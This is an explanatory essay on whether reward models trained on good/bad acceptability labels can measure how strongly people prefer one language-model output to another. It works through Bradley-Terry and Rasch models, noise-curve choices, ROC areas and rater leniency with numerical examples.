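# Can Reward Models Trained on Good/Bad Labels Measure How Strongly People Prefer One Output to Another?

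## Labels, comparisons and what "how strongly" can mean

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a language model's output and returns a single number, or score, that represents how good people would find the output. Developers usually make a reward model from a language model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a single number, then adjust the whole network until its scores fit a set of human judgments. Some developers use judgments from another AI system instead.

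Developers use the scores mainly to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward outputs that score well, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Best-of-N selection, which takes less compute, draws N outputs to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A company can also compare versions of a chatbot before release by their average scores on a fixed set of prompts, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

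### Three kinds of feedback

Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on the outputs of several language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One output names Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source. We can add an invented third output that contains only the words "Cyril Ramaphosa".

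An acceptability label is a yes/no judgment of a single output. Here the Zuma answer is labelled bad, and both Ramaphosa answers are labelled good. A rating is a score for one output on a scale with more steps, say 1 to 7, where the Zuma answer might get a 1 and the Ramaphosa answers a 5 and a 6. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. The person in PRISM preferred the longer Ramaphosa answer to the Zuma answer. Someone who compares the two Ramaphosa answers will probably prefer one of them too, although both are labelled good.

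Philosophers distinguish between calling one thing good and calling it better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports a proposal by Johan van Benthem to define preference using the label "good", under which a person prefers x to y if, of the two, x counts as good and y does not. If both count as good, the definition yields no preference. A single label has no degrees, which arise only when similar outputs get different labels because people disagree, one person wavers, or the outputs differ in ways the reward model doesn't detect.

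People often find it far easier to say which of two outputs they prefer than to assign well-calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Acceptability labels are more plentiful than comparisons and cheaper to collect, which led Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, to propose a method that trains a language model on them directly. Chatbot users produce such labels when they press thumbs up or thumbs down. Han and colleagues used both kinds of feedback in one system. One model predicted whether a user would put a heart on an output, and a separate helpfulness model learned from experts' pairwise comparisons.

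Developers also convert comparisons into labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into two labels, "desirable" for the winner and "undesirable" for the loser. Such a label still records a comparison, so it can mark an acceptable output as bad just because the other output was better.

### Two losses and one logistic function

A loss is the quantity that training minimizes. Both losses that matter here use the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability.

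An acceptability classifier is a reward model that learns from acceptability labels. It computes a raw score s for an output and converts it into p = σ(s), the probability that a person would label the output acceptable. Write z = 1 for the label "good" and z = 0 for "bad". The loss on one output is the binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

If the label is "good", the loss is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Over many similar outputs, the average loss is lowest when p equals the fraction that people labeled good.

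Reward models that learn from pairs usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a score r and assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also treats learning from comparisons as a classification problem, but it classifies pairs of outputs, and the prediction is the difference between their scores. Because this is so similar to classifying single outputs as good or bad, it is tempting to use an acceptability classifier's scores as if they came from pairs.

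Inverting the classifier's formula gives the raw score, s = log(p/(1 − p)), which is the log-odds of acceptance. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, 0.90 has 2.2, and 0.99 has 4.6. The score gap between two outputs is the difference between their log-odds. Between 0.90 and 0.99 the gap is 2.4, whereas between 0.50 and 0.59, which are just as far apart in probability, it is only 0.36. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the larger gap would predict that people choose the better output 92% of the time, and the smaller gap 59%. These predictions come entirely from judgments of single outputs, before anyone has compared the two.

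Adding the same constant to the Bradley-Terry scores of all outputs to a prompt changes no predicted preference, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that it does not change the best policy under RLHF's usual penalty either. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't show whether the best answer to one question is better than the worst answer to another. An acceptability classifier's scores, by contrast, have a meaningful zero, at which people would accept half of such outputs.

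Even so, the gap between two outputs' scores is often more robust than the probabilities. Meta users gave the heart reaction to about 0.1% of messages, and Han and colleagues enriched the training data until 10% of the examples had one. If the examples are drawn at random within each label, this enrichment multiplies every output's odds of getting a heart by about 111, which raises all of a well-fitted classifier's log-odds by about 4.7. Its probabilities are then much too high, but the gaps between its scores don't change.

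Training on pairs doesn't give score gaps a single fixed meaning either. Tang and colleagues show that the logistic loss recovers the true scores, up to a constant, if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A squared loss on the same data gives a different quantity, the average probability that an output beats the others in the data. If some feature perfectly separates winners from losers, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so their size depends on technical choices such as how long training runs.

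"Pointwise" has at least two meanings in this literature. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses "point-wise" for training on single judgments. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chatbot system at Meta, uses "pointwise" for a model that scores each output separately but learns from pairs.

### Why the size of a gap matters

What a gap between two scores means depends on the type of scale, as classified by Stevens (1946) in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, fixes only the order, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so one weight can be twice another. Stevens adds that calendar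 dates form an interval scale, while the periods between them form a ratio scale. Likewise, if reward scores form an interval scale, one gap between them can be twice as large as another.

Best-of-N selection needs only an ordinal scale, because any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the same output on top. RLHF also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. In the formula that Tang and colleagues use, ideal training multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. With β = 1, a gap of 0.36 multiplies those odds by about 1.4, and a gap of 2.4 multiplies them by about 11.

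The sizes also determine how training trades one prompt against another, because RLHF maximises an average over prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and its rival has slightly better style on the other two, so the rival wins two comparisons out of three. But if the medical correction is worth 100 units and each stylistic improvement 0.2, the model that corrects the error is far better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons without strengths cannot, in general, determine which model is better in such cases. They also show that these trades happen in practice. They tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a training run on pairwise data, and the loss on 27 of them was higher at the end than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

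Preference strength also matters within a single prompt when the result is uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. If the risky action succeeds nine times in ten, it has the higher expected value only if the gap in value between catastrophe and mediocre is less than nine times the gap between mediocre and good. Ranking the three results doesn't help with the decision, because their order is the same whichever action is better.

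### Four meanings of preference intensity

"How strongly do people prefer A to B?" can mean at least four things, and the same pair of outputs can score high on some of them and low on others. If two texts differ only by an obvious spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose the correct one, and will do so every time, yet most would call the difference slight and pay almost nothing to get the correct version. Each meaning therefore raises a different question about acceptability classifiers. Below, g is the difference between the classifier's scores for A and B.

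#### Choice reliability

How strongly a person prefers A can mean how often they pick it when shown the same pair many times, far enough apart that they don't repeat earlier answers from memory. A person who picks A 92 times out of 100 has a more reliable preference than one who picks it 59 times. Under this reading, the Bradley-Terry model describes one person whose choices are somewhat noisy. Such counts are rare because preference datasets typically hold one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so a reward model has to infer the frequencies from similar pairs. They also object to frequency as a measure of importance, because people would reject the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice almost equally often.

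A reward model measures choice reliability exactly if σ(g) equals the frequency with which a given person would choose A. A weaker requirement is that this frequency rises with g.

#### Population share

One measure of preference strength is the share of people who choose output A over output B when many people judge the pair once each. A share of 70% can arise because everyone wavers but leans toward A, or because 70% of people would always choose A and 30% would always choose B. One answer per person cannot distinguish these cases. If half the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the share is 50%, the same as if everyone were indifferent.

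Most preference data pool the answers of many people, so the share who choose A depends on who they are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that pooling does not recover a neutral human preference, because the way people are sampled and the loss function together determine how their views are combined. For an acceptability classifier, the question is whether σ(g) equals the share of people who would choose A when the comparisons and the labels come from the same population.

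#### Stated strength

A person can report how strong a preference is by ticking "slightly better" or "much better", or by judging that A beats B by more than C beats D. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) treat the second kind of judgment separately in *Basic Measurement Theory*. In their example, a listener compares the difference in pitch between two sounds with the difference between two others. This judgment relates four things, whereas an ordinary comparison relates two.

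Rating how strongly they prefer an output takes annotators extra effort, and they may not be able to judge it well. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore use indirect signs, such as how fast a person answers (quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences) and how far annotators agree. Using agreement means treating the share of people who prefer an output as a measure of how strongly they prefer it, which can mislead, as in the spelling mistake example.

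We can check whether people state stronger preferences for pairs with a larger gap g. Checking whether equal gaps correspond to equal stated differences is more demanding, and assumes that the steps between "slightly", "clearly" and "much" are equal. Stevens thought that most of the scales widely used by psychologists were only ordinal, meaning that they ranked things without establishing equal steps between ranks.

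#### Value in trade

The last meaning is how much a person would give up to have A instead of B. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would hypothetically pay for the improvement. They chose money because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, at least if each additional dollar matters equally to the person, whereas a grade of 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a grade of 1.

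Choices between lotteries can show the relative sizes of a person's preferences without involving money. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this approach to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose someone prefers output A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. That person values the step from C to B four times as much as the step from B to A.

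The gap g measures value in trade if it is proportional to what people would give up to get the preferred output, with the same factor on every prompt. A gap of 2.4 would then be worth as much on a question about drug doses as on a request for a birthday poem. Without a common factor, the gaps can't be used to trade off a medical correction against a better turn of phrase.

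## When a classifier's score gap equals a pairwise preference

Suppose people would accept output A 95% of the time, output B 80% and output C 50%, all in answer to the same prompt. Under certain conditions, these rates determine how often people would choose A over B or B over C, even if nobody has compared them. The conditions concern how often people choose an output, so they connect labels to preference strength only when strength means how reliably a person chooses one output over another, or what share of people prefer it. They don't connect labels to how strongly people say they prefer an output or how much they would give up to get it.

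### What cross-entropy recovers

Since 80% of people label output B good, the classifier's average cross-entropy loss on B is 0.526 if it predicts 0.7, 0.500 if it predicts 0.8 and 0.545 if it predicts 0.9. The slope of this loss with respect to the raw score s is σ(s) − 0.8, so training raises the score when the prediction σ(s) is below 0.8 and lowers it when the prediction is above 0.8. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score settles at the log-odds of the true acceptance probability. The odds of acceptance are 19 to 1 for A, 4 to 1 for B and even for C, so the log-odds are 2.94, 1.39 and 0.

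| Pair | Difference in acceptance probability | Score gap | Predicted preference for the first output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.15 | 1.56 | 82.6% |
| B and C | 0.30 | 1.39 | 80.0% |
| A and C | 0.45 | 2.94 | 95.0% |

The score gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, although the difference in probability is only half as large. From B to A, rejections fall from 20 in 100 to 5 in 100, so the odds of acceptance grow by a factor of 4.75, compared with a factor of 4 from C to B. As the last row shows, if the theory holds, the classifier's acceptance probability for an output is also the probability that people prefer it to an output they would accept half the time.

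Bayes' rule splits the log-odds into two parts. Suppose 100 people label each of the three outputs, which gives 225 good labels and 75 bad ones. Write p+(y|x) for the share of output y among the good labels for prompt x, p−(y|x) for its share among the bad labels, and π(x) for the share of all labels on that prompt that are good. Then

log-odds of acceptance = log[p+(y|x) / p−(y|x)] + log[π(x) / (1 − π(x))]

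Output A has 95 of the 225 good labels and 5 of the 75 bad ones, so its share of the good labels is 6.33 times its share of the bad ones. Good labels outnumber bad ones by 3 to 1, so A's odds of being labeled good are 6.33 × 3 = 19. A's score is the log of these odds, or log 6.33 + log 3. The log 3 term is the same for every output to the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one output's score from another's, leaving the difference between the logs of their share ratios.

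This cancellation makes the gaps robust to a common imbalance in user feedback. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that writes well but codes badly, so it gets thumbs up mostly on writing prompts and thumbs down mostly on coding prompts. In a separate classifier with unlimited data, this imbalance would affect only the prompt term. Jung and colleagues still need to correct for it because they train the language model itself as the classifier. They do so by giving more weight to thumbs-down examples whose prompts resemble the thumbs-up ones. In their setup, an output's score is proportional to the log of how much more likely the model has become to produce it. Since the probabilities of all outputs to a prompt must sum to one, these scores can't all rise or fall together, so the model can't account for the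 imbalance by adding a constant to every output's score.

### From two piles of outputs to a comparison

Nothing so far involves comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues provide a link to them. They start from a dataset in which each entry has a prompt, a winning output and a losing output, and ask when the Bradley-Terry model fits it. Their condition, positive–negative conditional independence, is that for any given prompt the winner and the loser come from two separate random draws:

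P(x, winner, loser) = P(x) · p+(winner|x) · p−(loser|x)

If this holds, the preferences in the data follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the score r(x, y) = log[p+(y|x) / p−(y|x)]. "Preference" here means the share of wins for A among the entries that contain both A and B. The proof compares the two ways in which the pair can occur:

P(A wins, B loses) / P(B wins, A loses) = [p+(A) · p−(B)] / [p+(B) · p−(A)] = e^(r(A) − r(B))

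In the example, we can draw one of the 225 good labels and one of the 75 bad ones. There are 95 × 20 = 1,900 ways to draw a good label for A and a bad one for B, and 80 × 5 = 400 ways to draw a good label for B and a bad one for A. A therefore wins in 1,900 of these 2,300 draws, or 82.6%, as in the table.

An acceptability classifier learns the same score, apart from the prompt term, if p+ and p− describe the outputs that people accept and reject. They do when a developer builds the pairs from those accepted and rejected outputs. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can enforce independence this way, by using separate "good" and "bad" generators. But nobody has then compared the two outputs in a pair, so the 82.6% reflects how the developer assembled the dataset. People who see A and B side by side may choose differently.

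Preference datasets, however, are usually made by having a language model produce two outputs and a person pick one. The winner and the loser are then not independent, even if the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, because an output's chance of losing depends on which output it is compared with. The theorem therefore has only a partial converse. Whenever preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, Pukdee and colleagues can construct some dataset with independent draws that has the same preference probabilities. They draw the losers from any distribution that covers all the outputs, and the winners from the same distribution with each output's weight multiplied by e^r. These constructed winners and losers need not resemble the outputs that people accept and reject. If everyone accepted all three of our outputs, comparisons between them could still follow the Bradley-Terry model,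 but the labels would contain no information about those comparisons.

Independence also fails if someone makes the good output by editing the bad one, an example Pukdee and colleagues give. The Bradley-Terry model may then not fit the data no matter what scores are used, in which case training on pairs finds the closest fit. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 0.066 when the data departed from the model and 0.028 when it followed the model.

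Because winners and losers are dependent, developers who split comparisons into single labels can get the wrong score gaps. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, train classifiers on such labels. These classifiers learn how often an output wins against the outputs it is compared with. Sun and colleagues want the scores only to put outputs in the right order, which they consider sufficient for choosing good ones. Suppose that people's choices match the last column of the table and that they compare each pair equally often. A then wins 88.8% of its comparisons, B 48.7% and C 12.5%. The log-odds of winning put the outputs in the right order but give gaps of 2.12 between A and B and 1.89 between B and C, both more than a third larger than the correct gaps of 1.56 and 1.39.

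Jung and colleagues prove a relation between the two losses that also stops short of equality. If the winner has score a and the loser score b, then

−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

The left side is the pairwise loss, and the right side is the classification loss on the two outputs. The inequality holds because (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^b) expands to 1 + e^(−(a − b)) plus two positive terms. A low classification loss therefore guarantees a low pairwise loss. The difference between the losses can be large, though. With A as the winner and B as the loser, the pairwise loss is 0.19 and the classification loss is 1.66. Jung and colleagues reduce this difference by subtracting a constant from all scores, ideally the midpoint between the two scores. Here, subtracting the midpoint lowers the classification loss to 0.76 without changing the score gap. This upper bound explains why training on labels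 tends to improve predictions of preferences, but the two losses can still be lowest at different score gaps.

### How a rater's leniency cancels

Test theory offers a derivation that starts from individual people. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch wanted to compare the questions in an intelligence test without the result depending on who had taken it. Rasch, in *An Individual-Centered Approach to Item Analysis with Two Categories of Answers*, used the answers of 1,094 army recruits, and assumed that the odds of a correct answer are the person's ability multiplied by the question's easiness. For acceptability labels, we can replace ability with the rater's leniency and easiness with the output's quality. After taking logarithms, the model becomes

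log-odds that a rater accepts an output = leniency + quality

Rasch called the multiplication rule "rather bold, possibly even artificial". The model also requires a person's answers to be independent of each other, given that person's ability. Answers to different questions can still correlate across people, because someone with high ability tends to get many questions right.

Write θ for a rater's leniency and q for an output's quality. The probability that the rater accepts A and rejects B is e^(θ + q(A)) / D, where D = (1 + e^(θ + q(A)))(1 + e^(θ + q(B))). The probability of the reverse is e^(θ + q(B)) / D. If the rater accepts exactly one of them, the probability that it is A is

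e^(θ + q(A)) / [e^(θ + q(A)) + e^(θ + q(B))] = σ(q(A) − q(B))

The rater's leniency cancels out, leaving the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater who accepts A 95% of the time and B 80% accepts only A with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and only B with probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. Of the cases where the rater accepts exactly one output, A's share is 0.19/0.23, or 82.6%. This equals the logistic function of 1.56, the difference between the two outputs' log-odds of acceptance. A stricter rater, whose odds of accepting any output are a quarter as high, accepts A 82.6% of the time and B 50%. This rater accepts only A with probability 0.413 and only B with probability 0.087, so A's share is again 82.6%.

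The cancellation lets us test the model. Rasch proposed dividing people into groups by any criterion, such as education or total score, and checking whether the ratio between the two items is the same in every group, apart from chance. For chatbot outputs, a developer could compare strict raters with lenient ones, but would need people who had each labelled both outputs. *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (Rasch, 1961) extended the method to any number of people and items. Each person's total number of correct answers replaces their unknown ability, so we can compare the items without knowing that ability.

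An ordinary acceptability classifier instead pools the labels of all raters and learns the average acceptance probability. If half the raters are like the lenient one above and half are like the strict one, they accept A 89% of the time on average and B 65%. The classifier's score gap is then 1.45, although each rater's gap is 1.56. Larger differences in leniency shrink the classifier's gap further.

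The derivation also covers only the cases in which exactly one output passes. The lenient rater accepts both A and B 76% of the time and rejects both 1% of the time, but someone comparing them must still choose in those cases. The Bradley-Terry formula holds if the person in effect keeps judging both outputs afresh until only one passes. The same labels fit equally well if the person instead tosses a coin whenever both outputs pass or both fail. A then wins against B only 57.5% of the time, and B wins against C 65% of the time. With coin tosses, the strength of the preference depends on the difference between the acceptance probabilities, so B over C is now the stronger preference.

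In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a different account of comparisons. Each item produces an impression that varies from moment to moment, and the person picks the item that makes the stronger one. Thurstone noticed that someone in a generous mood would think better of both of two handwriting samples. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, added a term for this leniency, which cancels when one impression is subtracted from the other. The comparison itself therefore removes the leniency that Rasch removes by calculation. Andrich showed that both methods lead to the same equation for the items' values if the logistic curve replaces Thurstone's normal curve. After rescaling, the two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere.

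The equation leaves the unit of measurement free in each method, so σ(g) isn't necessarily the right preference probability. If varying impressions are the only source of noise, a comparison is noisier than a yes/no judgment by a factor of √2, because it involves two impressions instead of one. Under the normal curve, acceptance rates of 95% and 80% put A and B at 1.64 and 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold. A then wins 71.5% of comparisons with B, where the logistic formula predicts 82.6%. B wins 72.4% of comparisons with C, so the order of the two preference strengths reverses here as well. The normal and logistic curves are almost identical in height, but near 100% a small difference in height corresponds to a large difference in distance from the threshold. Strong claims about gaps between outputs that nearly everyone accepts therefore depend on which curve is used, and the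 data can barely distinguish between the two.

Andrich cites a 1978 study by Wainer, Fairbank and Hough as evidence that the two methods agree in practice. People from four communities responded to single items about life events that require change. Fifty-one items fitted Rasch's model and had the same relative values in all four communities. Two groups of students then compared five of these items in pairs, and the resulting values matched the earlier ones after the zero point and unit were adjusted. This supports the view that gaps from labels can be proportional to gaps from comparisons, at least for a few items that had already passed a strict selection. Because the unit was adjusted, the study doesn't show that the gaps are equal.

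Jansen (1984) disputed the equivalence in *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*. According to Jansen, it depends on an unstated, restrictive assumption about the people making the judgments, which is unlikely to hold in practice and seems to conflict with Andrich's psychological reasoning for the equivalence.

### What the area under a ROC curve shows

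Yes/no judgments can predict choices without any assumption about the shape of the noise, but only if they cover many thresholds. Suppose a rater judges A and B many times at each of many levels of strictness. Plotting how often they accept A against how often they accept B at each level gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from signal detection theory. The area under the curve equals the proportion of times the rater would pick A when shown both, if they always pick the one that seems better at that moment.

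Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, credit this result to Green and Swets and illustrate it with medical images. One reader rated CT scans of 109 patients on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of these patients, 51 had a disease and 58 did not, giving 2,958 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. Hanley and McNeil counted a pair as 1 if the diseased patient's scan had the higher rating and as ½ if the ratings were equal. The total was 2,642, or 89.3% of the pairs, which equals the area under the ROC curve formed by joining the reader's points with straight lines. In effect, they reconstructed side-by-side comparisons from separate ratings. They add that a recognition memory experiment by Green and Moses had confirmed the equivalence with real choices.

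Acceptability labels normally reflect only one level of strictness per rater, so they give one point on the curve. In our example, that point represents acceptance rates of 80% for B and 95% for A, and many curves pass through it. Straight lines from the point to the two corners give an area of 57.5%, which is also the preference rate if a coin toss decides whenever both outputs get the same label. A curve that assumes equal normal noise for both outputs gives 71.5%, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts 82.6%. If the rater accepts A more often than B at every level of strictness, the area is above one half and A is the preferred output, but one point can't determine how strongly A is preferred.

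Developers also use the area under the curve to evaluate classifiers, where it is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen accepted output a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. For the 300 labels in our example, the area is 0.767. As Hanley and McNeil note, the calculation uses only the ranking of the scores, not their values. A classifier can therefore have an excellent area under the curve and badly wrong score gaps. If we changed the scores of A, B and C from 2.94, 1.39 and 0 to 100, 1 and 0, the area would still be 0.767, but the predicted preference for A over B would rise from 82.6% to practically 100%.

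### The assumptions behind the equality

For σ(g) to equal the frequency with which people choose A over B on the same prompt, the derivations above need the following assumptions:

- The classifier has learned the true acceptance probabilities. With limited data, neural networks are often overconfident.
- For outputs to the same prompt, the chance that a judgment enters the training data may depend on whether it is "good" or "bad", but not on anything else about the output.
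- The same population provides the labels and makes the comparisons. Its members are equally lenient, or the classifier takes account of who is judging and leniency simply adds to quality in the log-odds.
- Given a rater's leniency, the judgments of A and B are independent, so a rater who happens to reject one is no more likely to reject the other.
- People use the same standard of quality for labelling and comparing. When both outputs would pass, or neither would, they still choose A and B in the same ratio as when only one passes. This is an assumption about psychology, and only experiments can test it.

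## Why the same labels can hide different intensities

A noise curve turns an output's distance from the acceptance threshold into the probability that a person accepts it. In the running example, people accept output A 95% of the time, B 80% and C 50%. Logistic and normal noise curves both fit these rates perfectly, but switching from logistic to normal reverses which estimated gap is larger, A–B or B–C. Many other curves also fit perfectly, and some give very different gaps.

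### The choice of noise curve

| Noise curve | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | A–B gap divided by B–C gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Normal | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Logistic | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| Cauchy | 4.94 | 1.38 | 3.59 |

Each row has its own unit, so only the last column is comparable across rows. Uniform noise spreads people's impressions evenly over a fixed range. Cauchy noise looks like a bell curve but produces extreme impressions far more often. Under Cauchy noise, even an excellent output sometimes makes a terrible impression, so an output needs very high quality to reach 95% acceptance.

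The labels can't be used to determine which row is right, because each output has only one acceptance rate, and any continuous, rising curve can produce that rate at some level of quality. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, describe the same problem for choices between two options. They call it a well-known but rarely stated fact that nothing can be learned about preferences from choice frequencies without an assumption about the noise. Depending on the assumption, an analyst can reach almost any conclusion about preferences.

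Comparisons do put some limits on the curve, because the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C 94.1% of the time with logistic noise and 95.4% with normal noise. A large enough experiment could detect this difference. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) uses this additivity to show that comparisons can determine the scores, except for their unit and a constant for each prompt, even if the shape of the curve is unknown. The result needs at least three possible outputs per prompt, a rich variety of pairs and a single curve that applies to all of them.

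Single labels allow a similar test if we know who gave them. The stricter rater from the previous section, who accepts B 50% of the time, accepts A 82.6% of the time with logistic noise but would accept it only 78.9% of the time with normal noise. Telling the two kinds of noise apart would take roughly 450 labels of A from such raters, even if we knew the other three rates exactly. Ordinary user feedback rarely includes that many labels of one output, although a developer could pool evidence across many outputs.

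Simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) illustrate how much assuming the wrong curve can bias estimated scores. When the noise was normal, the Bradley-Terry estimate of one item's score had a bias of more than 0.16, while a method that doesn't assume a particular curve had almost none. The same happened with logistic noise of a different spread, so at least part of this error is only a difference in units. When the noise had exactly the form that Bradley-Terry assumes, its estimates usually had the smaller bias.

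### Outputs that everyone accepts

The curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where small errors in the acceptance rate also distort the predicted preference most. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which two outputs are each compared with a third. The arithmetic is the same if the acceptance threshold replaces the third output. Suppose people accept B 98% of the time. If they accept A 98.01% of the time, the logistic formula predicts that A beats B in 50.1% of comparisons. If they accept A 99.99% of the time, which is less than two percentage points higher, the prediction rises to 99.5%.

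No developer can measure acceptance that precisely for a single output. If 100 people label an output and all call it good, the true acceptance rate could still be anything above about 97%, and the log-odds anything above about 3.5, at the usual 95% confidence level. Confirming a rate of at least 99.99% would take about 30,000 labels with no rejections.

If people's judgments contain no noise, the labels show only which side of the threshold an output is on. An output that barely passes and one that is far better both get "good" every time. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) state more generally in *Time is Knowledge* that if a person answers yes whenever a hidden quantity exceeds a threshold, the share of yes answers shows only how often the quantity exceeds it. Without further assumptions, that share implies nothing about the quantity's mean.

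A classifier will give different scores to two outputs that everyone accepts, but the size of the gap depends largely on how the developer trained the classifier. Finer grades don't automatically solve this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on comparisons with grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and the models also learn the thresholds between grades. They prove that if some set of scores and thresholds puts every training example in its correct grade, no finite scores minimize the loss, because multiplying all those scores and thresholds by a number greater than one always lowers it. A penalty on large values stops this growth, but its strength then partly determines the size of the gaps.

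When people accept two outputs almost every time, a stricter question separates them better than more labels of the same kind. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the outputs lie 3 and 5 units above the ordinary threshold. People accept them 99.87% and 99.99997% of the time, a difference that no realistic number of labels could reliably detect. If the threshold for "good enough to publish unedited" is 4 units higher, asking that question instead gives acceptance rates of 16% and 84%. Similarly, a more lenient question can separate outputs that everyone rejects.

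### Strict and lenient raters

When a classifier pools the labels of strict and lenient raters, its gaps shrink, and the effect can be much larger than the drop from 1.56 to 1.45 in the previous section. Let A have a quality of +1 and B a quality of −1, and let half of the raters have a leniency of +2 and the other half −2:

| | Accept A | Accept B | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient raters | 95% | 73% | 2.00 |
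| Strict raters | 27% | 5% | 2.00 |
| All raters pooled | 61% | 39% | 0.90 |

Under the assumptions of the previous section, every rater would choose A over B 88% of the time, but the pooled classifier predicts 71%. It has no information about who is judging, so it treats differences between raters as noise in each person's judgment.

Multiplying every gap by the same constant wouldn't correct them, because they don't all shrink by the same factor. With the same raters, two outputs of quality +5 and +3 have a pooled gap of 1.86, although their true gap is also 2. Both are good enough that even strict raters usually accept them, so differences in leniency matter less. The shrinkage can also vary between prompts, because people may agree on what counts as working code but not on what counts as an acceptable joke. A true gap of 1.5 between two programs could then stay at 1.5 while a true gap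 of 2 between two jokes shrinks to 0.90, making the weaker preference look stronger.

The problem gets worse if different people judge different outputs. If only strict raters label A and only lenient raters label B, A's acceptance rate is 27% and B's is 73%. The classifier would score B higher, although every rater prefers A. This can't happen in a side-by-side comparison, where the same person judges both.

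Assigning outputs to raters at random prevents this reversal but not the shrinkage. To undo the shrinkage, a developer needs to know which rater gave each label, and needs each rater to label several outputs so that the classifier can estimate their leniency. Even then, the correction works only if people differ mainly in leniency. If one person values brevity and another wants detail, they will have opposite preferences between a short and a long answer, and correcting for leniency doesn't remove that disagreement.

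### Wavering and divided raters

Like a preference share, an acceptance rate of 60% can come from people who each accept the output 60% of the time, or from a population in which 60% always accept it and the rest always reject it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that economists interpret the randomness in models of noisy choice both ways, so the recovered utility can represent either one person's true preference or a population average. Asking people to label the same output twice would distinguish the two cases. People with firm views would repeat their first label every time, while people who waver would repeat it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), provided they had forgotten it.

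Disagreement among people also affects which output wins a comparison. Suppose 60% of people firmly accept A and 40% firmly accept B. The gap in log-odds is 0.81, which predicts that A wins 69% of comparisons. If no one accepts both outputs, everyone accepts exactly one, and A wins 60%. If everyone who accepts B also accepts A, then 20% of people accept only A, 40% accept both and 40% accept neither. A could then win anywhere from 20% to 100% of comparisons, depending on which output people in the last two groups choose. Having the same people label both outputs would reveal the overlap, but finding A's share would still require direct comparisons from the 80% who gave both outputs the same label.

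The output that people accept more often can even be worse on average. Suppose people's impressions of A follow a normal curve with a mean 1 unit above the threshold for acceptance and a standard deviation of 1. Their impressions of B follow a normal curve with a mean 2 units above it and a standard deviation of 4, because B is a daring joke that some people adore and others hate. People accept A 84% of the time and B only 69%, although B is better on average.

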